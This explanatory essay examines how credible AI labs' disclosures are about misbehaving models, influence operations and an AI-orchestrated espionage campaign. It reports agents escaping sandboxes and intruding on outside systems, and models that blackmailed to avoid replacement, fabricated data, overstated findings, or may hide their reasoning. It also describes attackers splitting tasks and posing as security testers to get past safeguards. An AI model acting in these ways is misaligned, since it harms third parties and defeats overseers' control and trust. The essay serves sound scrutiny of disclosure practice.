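# The credibility of AI labs' disclosures about misbehaving models and AI-generated disinformation

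## What do AI labs disclose about misbehaviour, and what would make a disclosure credible?

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the largest. A disclosure is a lab's public statement that hackers or propagandists have used its model to do harm, or that the model itself has done something it should not have done. Disclosures became widely debated in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that models being tested had got into the computers of uninvolved organisations.

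Such reports are hard to judge because the lab runs the tests and holds the logs, so it is usually the main source of evidence and sometimes the only one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations without permission. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. If the company had not disclosed the incidents, the public would very probably not know about them. The lab also has an interest in how it presents an incident, since it sells the model and competes with other labs to look both capable and careful.

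### The basic terms

Misuse is harm that people do with a model, as when a gang has a chatbot write fraudulent emails. Misalignment is behaviour of a model that goes against what its developers or users intended. OpenAI defines it similarly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. A lab may have a stake in which term is used, because the term affects who is blamed. A misused model may work exactly as its user wishes, and the blame falls mostly on the user, whereas misalignment draws attention to the lab that trained and ran the model. A lab can also attribute an incident to a badly configured test, which presents the fault as a minor operational error.

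Most of the incidents of 2026 involved agents, which are models that take actions over many steps with tools such as a browser or a terminal (the window in which a programmer types commands). The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* lists email, web browsing and writing code among agents' abilities, and points out that their errors can therefore have consequences outside the conversation. For this reason developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. In Anthropic's tests, however, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, although Claude's written instructions stated that it had no access.

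A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes while it works towards an answer. Labs often quote it to explain what a model did. It is evidence, but it may not show the model's actual reasons. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites work from Anthropic and OpenAI suggesting that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide this text. In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of the year's incidents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) treat traces as "accounts", a sociologist's term for the explanations people offer when someone questions their conduct.

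### Four kinds of disclosure

Threat reports are about misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how its team detects suspicious activity, investigates it, works out who is behind it "where the evidence allows", and bans the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude rebuild his malicious software whenever security products began to detect it. Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel cases, and that they are not typical. Readers can learn from such a report what misuse has been possible, but almost nothing about how common it is.

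A system card is the document a lab publishes alongside a model to report its test results and known faults. The card for Claude Mythos 5, for example, includes two tests of how well the model finds new security holes in software. OpenAI has also used system cards to report misalignment, which delays disclosure of a finding until the model is ready for release.

In a staged experiment, researchers invent a situation and watch what the model does. Lemieux and Abouzeid summarise one that Anthropic published in 2025, in which 16 models worked in simulated companies under threat of replacement and some of them chose blackmail or leaked information. How often models misbehave in such an experiment depends on the scenario. Researchers often revise it until it produces the behaviour they are looking for, so the results cannot show how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

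Reports of real incidents describe events that affected actual people or systems. Anthropic's July 2026 report is one example. It describes how Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language, and 15 real computers ran it within about an hour.

OpenAI made a useful distinction in September 2026. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*, the company said it needed standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". System cards and staged experiments describe properties, meaning what a model tends to do under given conditions, and an outsider with access to the model can run the test again. An incident happens only once, and the evidence for it consists of logs, most of which belong to the lab.

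For a long time, incident reports followed no set routine. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it had waited to collect several cases. Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee may flag a case, and technical staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News reports that OpenAI allows six business days for a case that is ready and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, but sets no fixed limit for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify an outside party. The most serious incidents will presumably fall into this last group. OpenAI published six reports with the framework. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as behaviour observed in the previous six months, while The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose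 AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* dates the earliest case to October 2025, eleven months before publication. Both may be right if OpenAI noticed that case months after it happened.

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compared three accounts from that summer and found that each gave a different level of detail. The most thorough, in its judgement, came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models but does not sell them.

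### Four questions that disputes run together

A disclosure about misbehaviour raises four separate questions: whether the event happened, which system or person did it, why, and whether the published record is complete. People who argue about a disclosure tend to answer all of these at once. They may doubt that a break-in happened because they distrust the lab's account of its model's motives, or accept that account because they have seen proof of the break-in. But a disclosure can be entirely right on one question and entirely wrong on another, as an invented case shows.

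Suppose that a lab called Alder asks an agent to tidy a test database, and the agent deletes forty backup files at an outside hosting firm. Alder reports that its agent deleted the files on 3 March because an engineer's instruction was ambiguous, and that there were no other such cases. The hosting firm's own logs confirm the forty deletions and show that they were all made with an access key it had issued to Alder. In May, an Alder engineer repeats the task with a clear instruction, and the agent deletes the backups again, because its training had rewarded it for freeing disk space. A colleague then finds two more deletions, made in February at a different firm, which Alder had missed because it searched only the logs for March.

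Nobody at Alder lied. The report was right that the event had happened and about attribution, which is the finding that a particular actor or model carried out an act. But it was wrong about completeness and in its causal explanation, the account of why the model acted as it did. The hosting firm's confirmation was real, but it could not have exposed either error because the firm could see only what had happened on its own machines, not Alder's training or Alder's other logs.

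Anthropic's report of July 2026 was similar. Claude's actions were never in doubt, but the company judged the three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model and runs it), partly because Claude had written in its reasoning traces that the targets were simulated. As Lemieux and Abouzeid recount, Anthropic concluded in September that this reasoning had been biased, and a later review found a fourth incident that the first search had missed.

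Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence in who acted separately from confidence in why. Their table of the year's incidents and experiments has 16 rows, of which 13 are rated high on the actor but only one is rated high on the cause. That one covers academic experiments on price-setting by software, where researchers could vary the conditions. Half of the rows are rated low on cause. The two scholars worked from public documents, so their ratings reflect how much the labs and others have published, not how much anyone knows.

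Completeness is harder still, because an incident is disclosed only if somebody notices it and somebody then chooses to publish it. OpenAI warned that its six reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". To judge frequency, readers need the total number of runs, including uneventful ones. Of the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid examined, only the one reported by the UK AI Security Institute came with that total. Ten of its 122 runs included unsanctioned actions.

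Outsiders have also tried to record misbehaviour. Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’* (2026) describes a study by the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, which gathered nearly 700 cases of apparent scheming from users' posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Users post what surprises them, and a rising count may partly reflect more people using agents. But the collection is worth having simply because no lab chose which cases to include.

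### What makes testimony credible

Courts and historians have long had to weigh claims from witnesses with something to gain, and what they look for applies fairly well to AI labs' disclosures.

A disclosure is more credible when it damages the speaker, because people seldom invent things that make them look bad. This test is unusually hard to apply to AI labs, since a model that breaks out of its sandbox looks both dangerous and impressive. One of OpenAI's six reports is a clearer case. It describes a model that failed to find some earnings figures, made them up, and presented them as data from the source. No customer wants that, and admitting it doesn't make the model look more capable. The labs seem aware that disclosures can look like boasts. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, writes that OpenAI kept one candid report off its official account because it feared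 the report would look like self-promotion. If so, suspicion of hype can make a lab quieter about things the public ought to know.

Detail makes a disclosure more credible when outsiders can check it. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs is exact, but only Anthropic can verify it. The upload to PyPI is easier to check, because the registry's security systems removed the package and its operators could contradict a false account. Threat reports offer a similar check when they include indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack, such as addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders can look for. A lab that publishes them risks others looking and finding nothing. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and most of the transcripts, saying this was to protect the victims. IST asked to see the instructions the models were given in the tests, because poorly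 written instructions can produce the same log as a misbehaving model.

Outside confirmation supports a disclosure more strongly than detail does, provided that the source is really independent. It can come from independent discovery, where someone outside the lab detects the incident without the lab's help, or from third-party verification, where an outside body checks the lab's account, usually with access the lab has granted. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about a review with access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. Such a reviewer would see far more than a victim of the incident could, but would depend on the lab for access.

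The best evidence is a record that the lab does not control. In September 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). By contrast, labs hold their models' reasoning traces and choose which lines to quote.

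Outside records and witnesses mostly help show whether an event happened and who was behind it. Someone has to rerun the model under changed conditions to learn why it happened, and search the lab's logs to learn whether the record is complete. The public relies most on the lab's own account for those last two questions.

### Boasting and hiding

One suspicion raised by almost every disclosure is that the lab is exaggerating to advertise its power. Mint's *AI doomsaying*, an opinion column, argues that AI companies are preparing trillion-dollar share listings and that stories of conspiring agents hold investors' attention better than good news would. This establishes a motive to exaggerate, but it does not show that any particular report is false.

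The other suspicion is that labs hide what embarrasses them, and the evidence for it is more direct. The Business Times relays a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki episode and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The newspaper adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public.

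Critics can accuse the same disclosure of being self-promotional and of understating the problem. When OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, the researcher Timnit Gebru called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and said it underplayed how serious the incident was. The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) also quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation. He said nobody would marvel at the chemical if a chemical company announced that an especially potent product had eaten through its container.

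Chaudhry's comparison explains how both charges can be true. An account of an incident can exaggerate the model's ability while playing down the company's conduct, and praising the model's ingenuity even helps draw attention away from who left the container weak. A lab with several incidents can also choose which to disclose. It can publicise one that flatters it, or one that a victim is about to reveal, and say nothing about the rest. Economists study this kind of choice as voluntary disclosure. Researchers who want to publish a finding and lawyers who want to withhold it may also have shaped the same text.

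In its July report, Anthropic volunteered intrusions that the victims had not noticed, which is hard to reconcile with a simple policy of concealment. But the report also ends by listing ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's: Anthropic had found them through its own review, its models had got out by an open path while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw, and its newest model had stopped when it realised the target was real.

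## What became of the labs' warnings that their models could write disinformation?

Critics complained that a lab's warning doubles as an advertisement even before the agent incidents. They said so in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. The company feared that people would use it for disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Propagandists have since used such models this way, as OpenAI feared. It is much less clear whether the results persuade many people, and most of the evidence on both points comes from the labs.

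### GPT-2 and the staged release

Fluent writing is dual use, because a model that can write a clear news report can write a false one just as clearly. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) points out that research on general language tasks had already produced systems that propagandists could use, so nobody has to build one for that purpose. Sometimes the harmful and harmless uses are almost identical. Anthropic banned a user in Kenya who had Claude write tweets in batches of 50, worded to look like spontaneous praise for a government minister. The user followed the same procedure to advertise shops.

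In February 2019 OpenAI released only a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It withheld the training data and the larger versions, including the full model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's later report on the release, lists the misuses it had in mind: fake news, emails that impersonate real people, and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, then one with 774 million, and the full model nine months after the first release. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped this would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

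Critics replied that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention, and that nobody could check its claims about a model it would not share. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) mentions the debate and adds that some researchers still recommend releasing models in stages. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access, so that auditors can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing that access.

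The release report did not settle the argument. OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse so far" and gave this as one reason for publishing the two largest versions. Critics could take the finding to mean that there had never been much danger, while OpenAI could answer that people had had little chance to misuse a model it was holding back. OpenAI would also have had trouble detecting misuse, because people downloaded GPT-2 and ran it on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see what they wrote with it. ChatGPT and Claude, by contrast, run on servers that the labs control or rent, so the labs can search what users ask for, which is how they came to see their models being used for propaganda.

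### How a lab finds a propaganda campaign

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion by deception, usually while hiding who is behind it. Social media companies tend to notice one after its posts are already circulating. An AI lab may see it earlier, while someone is still asking its chatbot to plan the campaign and make up supporters.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that a single request for a political post proves nothing, so investigators look for patterns in how an account behaves. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes one such investigation. It began with AI-written social media posts that promoted a supposed expert community in Israel, the International Burke Institute. The users wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign that a Russian had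 written the text. Investigators found the posts on several platforms and followed them to the institute's website. An article there referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, which is what Germans call that coalition, so the article had probably been machine-translated. OpenAI then checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

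Users often reveal more than an investigator could have worked out. Iranian users of Anthropic's models disguised their location but named their institutions and jobs in conversation. Many operators also have a chatbot write reports to their superiors, which lets the lab read about parts of the operation that didn't involve AI. In February 2026, OpenAI banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement that had tried to use ChatGPT to discredit Japan's prime minister. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, as saying the case "revealed a lot" about China's covert operations.

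The labs' published reports usually contain a narrative, some screenshots and an estimate of reach. For many of its cases, Anthropic also includes indicators of compromise, such as websites and accounts. Security researchers had complained that its 2025 espionage report lacked them. OpenAI did not disclose in its October 2026 report how many accounts it had banned or who ultimately ran them, as CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* points out.

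### One operation, step by step

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a disinformation operation in France. In mid-2025, someone there registered the domains for about 70 news sites within ten weeks and presented each site as an independent local newsroom. Anthropic traced the sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency. The operator used software to send Claude articles by real journalists and request politically slanted versions in a fixed format, with links that would help the sites rank well in search engines. Sometimes the operator requested versions of the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. The sites published the articles under the names of reporters who did not exist. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories.

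The sites revealed their connection on 11 September 2025, when they published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. They also shared a hosting set-up, which led investigators to a single operator. Anthropic suspects that a client with a stake in the conflict was paying the operator, because 318 articles dealt with Congo and typically supported its government. It could not identify the client and found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

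The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic examined got little visible response. The company says it stopped the operation early, before it could build a real audience. That is a generous reading, because the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the sites had thousands of articles and at least eleven weeks after their slip in September to attract readers. The ban may have prevented some readership, but it is at least as likely that hardly anyone wanted to read the articles.

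### The Breakout Scale and the grades of 2026

Both labs grade reach on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, before he joined OpenAI. Its six categories measure how far a campaign's content has spread beyond the accounts that planted it, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

| Category | What puts an operation there | Operations graded there in 2026 |
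|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no sign of spread beyond the campaign | Kenyan tweets; a Chinese cluster called "Tech and Tariffs" |
| 2 | Several platforms, little sign that real people took it up | LKM's news sites; an election platform aimed at Malaysia; an Iranian opposition network |
| 3 | Several platforms, some sign of real audiences | Iranian state institutions; fake news in Bangladesh; an Emirati campaign; the Burke Institute |
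| 4 | Established media carry the content | Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic; Iran's "Bogus Bylines" |
| 5 | Politicians or other prominent people respond | Russia's "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | A change of policy, other concrete action or a call to violence | None |

The grades are less exact than they look. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 because matching videos had appeared on several channels and platforms, but found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those accounts. It put LKM in Category 2 on similar evidence. Anthropic gave no grade to a group of users, including a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who produced material for Russian state media, although it says state broadcasters gave these operations their widest real audiences.

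OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, contains the two highest grades for OpenAI's cases. In the Bogus Bylines case, Iranian accounts used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets ran almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The same operators produced batches of social media comments that attracted little response, and used misleading calculations in internal reports to exaggerate their success, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

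Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. Russian operators ran a sham research organisation in Latin America through an invented woman named Mia Clark, and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. In their boldest claim, the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) recounts the full sequence.

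Anyone can look up the school event and the politician's reaction. The claim that Russians arranged the event is harder to check, because in these accounts it comes from the operators' own reports to their superiors. OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for things they had not done and asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim. If they did arrange the event, the grade is fair.

But we can learn little from this case about machine-written disinformation. The operators mainly used ChatGPT for their internal reports, and they could have fooled the schools without it. Much of what the sham centre published was original research by its employees, as Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

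### What "little reach" can mean

Anthropic reports that most of the influence content it discovered drew little or no real engagement. There is some reason to believe this, because a lab that wanted to exaggerate the threats it had stopped would prefer to report larger audiences. But Anthropic also has an interest in finding that the propagandists achieved little, since it sold them the tool they used.

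Labs are poorly placed to know how many people an operation reached. Anthropic says it can't follow an operation's content once it is published. From then on it depends on public traces, industry data and other people's research, and the public figures are often unreliable. The Malaysian platform's dashboards showed likes and views in the millions, but its own software had produced the numbers. A fake outlet called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers on X, but OpenAI distrusted that figure because the account appeared to have been hijacked.

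Grades can also rest on claims that later look weak. In October 2024, OpenAI placed an African-themed Russian operation in Category 3, largely because it appeared to have "information partnerships". When OpenAI (2025) revisited the operation, it reported that the main X account had 172 followers. The YouTube channel listed some 255,000 views, but OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had re-shared the videos or cited them in the media.

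Disinformation can do harm without reaching a large audience. Users whom Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts, some of them inside Iran. The operation got a 2. A person in Iran who confides in an impersonator may be in serious danger even if nobody else reads the conversation. The Emirati campaign wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, where a few dozen listeners may matter more than a million readers on X.

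Chatbots can also read disinformation and pass it on to users. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) warns that language models sometimes link to sites that belong to foreign information operations. A fake news site with no human visitors could still reach people this way, and counts of likes and shares would not measure that reach.

When a lab reports that a campaign had little reach, it means that investigators found few signs of a real audience for the content they could trace. This is useful evidence about that campaign, but it cannot show that the campaign would have stayed small without the ban, or that propagandists using other models are doing equally badly.

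### What people outside the labs found

In August 2025 researchers released evidence from leaked internal documents of GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates durable online personas. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University discuss its use against the 2020 Hong Kong protests and in Taiwan on a Lawfare podcast. The documents also concern profiles of American lawmakers, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025).

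There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic had reported GoLaxy before the leak. They may have had nothing to report, because a company that runs a freely available model on its own computers leaves no trace in a lab's logs, just as GPT-2's users left none in OpenAI's. This is a serious limit on the labs' reports, since a well-funded state contractor can easily avoid American chatbots, while a lone operator in Nairobi may not bother. Leaked documents are limited too, because they may describe what a company hoped to sell, and Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) says only that GoLaxy "seems to be" using generative AI in this way.

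Outsiders have also led labs to operations they had missed. Two of Anthropic's nine influence cases began with a tip. OpenAI supplied the one about the Kenyan tweets, after users it had dealt with returned to its platform. The other came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group and had found that Wagner set up and funded Radio Lengo Songo. Anthropic's logs showed that a Russian-speaking user in Bangui was using Claude to produce scripts against France, employment contracts that demanded loyalty to Russia, and forged government documents for the station. This is the best-supported of the nine cases because the investigators knew about the station and the people while Anthropic could see the prompts, so each could confirm something the other could not see.

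The Burke Institute case has also had some outside checking. The institute published an angry, unsigned statement disputing *Le Monde*'s coverage of OpenAI's findings. The institute's website had claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied, and CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the statement did not address this denial. Readers can compare the copied articles with the originals, but only OpenAI can confirm that the people promoting them were in Russia. OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how those people were connected to a few real people who seem to have represented the institute in Israel.

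Sometimes the lab has a stake in the subject of the propaganda. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (June 2026) reported that Chinese accounts had posed as Americans to criticise data centres. OpenAI needs data centres and faces genuine local opposition to them, so it benefits if the public associates that opposition with China. That is a reason to want independent scrutiny, particularly of any suggestion that foreign propaganda explains the opposition, though not a reason to think the accounts were invented. To its credit, OpenAI gave the Tech and Tariffs cluster the lowest possible grade.

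Fewer people are now in a position to look for election disinformation. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that social media companies have cut the teams that policed it and the Trump administration has dismantled government teams that worked against it. OpenAI and Anthropic have opened "war rooms" for the 2026 midterm elections. The Brennan Center for Justice, a voting rights group, independently tested AI tools and found that popular chatbots generally pushed back on election conspiracy theories, but that AI tools regularly produced text, images and videos that could undermine confidence in the vote.

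### Can the models persuade?

The best measurement of persuasive ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute rather than at a lab.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

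| Human persuaders | How many | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also almost completely unable to tell when they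 were being misled. The share of false claims they heard had almost no correlation with whether they thought the other side had lied. For anyone worried about disinformation, this is the most troubling result in the paper, because a propagandist loses very little by making false claims.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person relative to the control group, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

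Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

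These experiments show what a model can do to someone who has agreed to a long conversation with it. A propagandist has to get that conversation first. LKM's sites and the Kenyan tweets were written for strangers who could scroll past. Of Anthropic's nine influence cases, only the fake activist on Telegram looks much like the experiments, and he had the added advantage that people already trusted him. Nobody has published a measurement of how many opinions he changed.

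Tailoring messages to each reader may add less than people feared. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews conflicting studies. One found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better, but a much larger set of experiments found only small gains.

### Overstated or underestimated?

People who think the danger is overstated can point to a long run of unimpressive campaigns. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report of this kind, in May 2024, scored above 2 (Dark Reading, *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, 2024). Most of the operations in the table above still scored 3 or less, although the models had improved enormously. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study for the research company Graphika, found that AI had mainly helped influence operations produce more content faster,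 rather than making them more sophisticated as researchers had expected. Its subtitle calls the product "AI slop". More text does not help propagandists much if their problem is getting attention. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves note that messages usually differ far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are.

The opposite case is that the record looks reassuring because it consists of the operators who got caught, many of them through carelessness. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) argues that AI removes much of the clumsy repetition that used to give fake accounts away to investigators. It cites a study in which evaluators could not tell AI-written election disinformation from real journalism in more than half of cases, and a count of over 1,200 AI-generated fake news sites by 2024. A competent operator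 would hide its origins, use a model no lab can monitor, and never appear in a threat report. GoLaxy, which was exposed only by a leak, suggests that such operators exist.

The second argument is right about the bias in the record, but its figures measure how much disinformation there is and how well it passes for journalism, not its effect on readers. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns but still treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. That seems the right position for now. OpenAI's 2019 warning correctly predicted what people would try, but its prediction of damage remains unproven. The labs' own data cannot prove or refute that prediction, because the damage would happen on other companies' platforms and in readers' minds.

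The sceptics' case depends on attention remaining scarce, but that is changing. Hundreds of millions of people now start conversations with chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could sway political contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for. This would require no fake accounts, and a threat report about users would not reveal it.

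## How much evidence must a report of misuse publish to be believed?

Anyone can read a propaganda campaign's posts, so outsiders could check at least part of what OpenAI wrote about the Burke Institute. The traces of a hacking campaign are on the victims' machines and in the lab's logs, which the public cannot see. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a hacking campaign and published almost none of these traces. Critics objected to several of its claims, each of which needs different evidence. Confirmation from one victim would show that a break-in happened, but only the lab's logs could show that an AI did most of the work.

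### The campaign as Anthropic described it

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company named GTG-1002 and called Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic noticed the group in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic wrote that it had "validated a handful of successful intrusions".

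The operators had built software that split each attack into small jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Claude then surveyed networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value.

People chose the targets, approved the move from surveying to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic estimated that people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign and that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It believed this was the first documented large cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

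Anthropic also admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results. Anthropic had to check them too, because a log in which Claude reports entering a network may be wrong. The word "validated" implies that Anthropic confirmed the handful of intrusions by some means other than Claude's logs, but the company did not explain how.

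### The missing indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes him as saying, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report."

Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same attackers had targeted them. Murray contrasts Anthropic's report with an advisory on Chinese espionage from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners, which did include detailed indicators.

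A conventional threat report usually contains several other things that outsiders can check.

| Item | Who can check it, and how | What Anthropic published on GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses and domains | Any organisation can search its network records for them | None |
| File fingerprints (short codes computed from a file's contents) | Defenders can search for the same file, and researchers with a copy can analyse it | None |
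| Dates and times | Victims can compare them with their own logs | The month of detection and the length of the investigation |
| Techniques | Security companies can test whether their products detect them | General phases, with two worked examples |
| Grounds for attribution | Other investigators can compare them with what they know about the group | None in the report, some in later interviews and testimony |
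| Victims, or their sector and country | Journalists and regulators can ask them | Four sectors in "multiple countries" |

Conventional investigators also work from different evidence than AI labs do. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours spent investigating break-ins during 2025. These investigators examine the victim's machines, so they can see what an intruder did there but may learn little about how he planned it. An AI lab sees the instructions the attacker gave the model but much less of what happened inside the victim's network. A victim's confirmation would therefore be especially valuable when a lab reports a successful intrusion.

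Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements. He told CyberScoop it was "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public", which states a preference but doesn't give a reason for it.

Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic published no indicators is the objection that bears most directly on whether the campaign happened. But Anthropic could have had evidence it didn't publish. Indicators would also have proved less than usual here, because GTG-1002 relied mostly on common open-source tools, which leave the same traces when legitimate testers use them. Even an exact match between an attacker's address and a victim's log would show only that someone had broken in from that address, not whether Claude or a person had chosen each step.

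### Ordinary tools and an unexplained percentage

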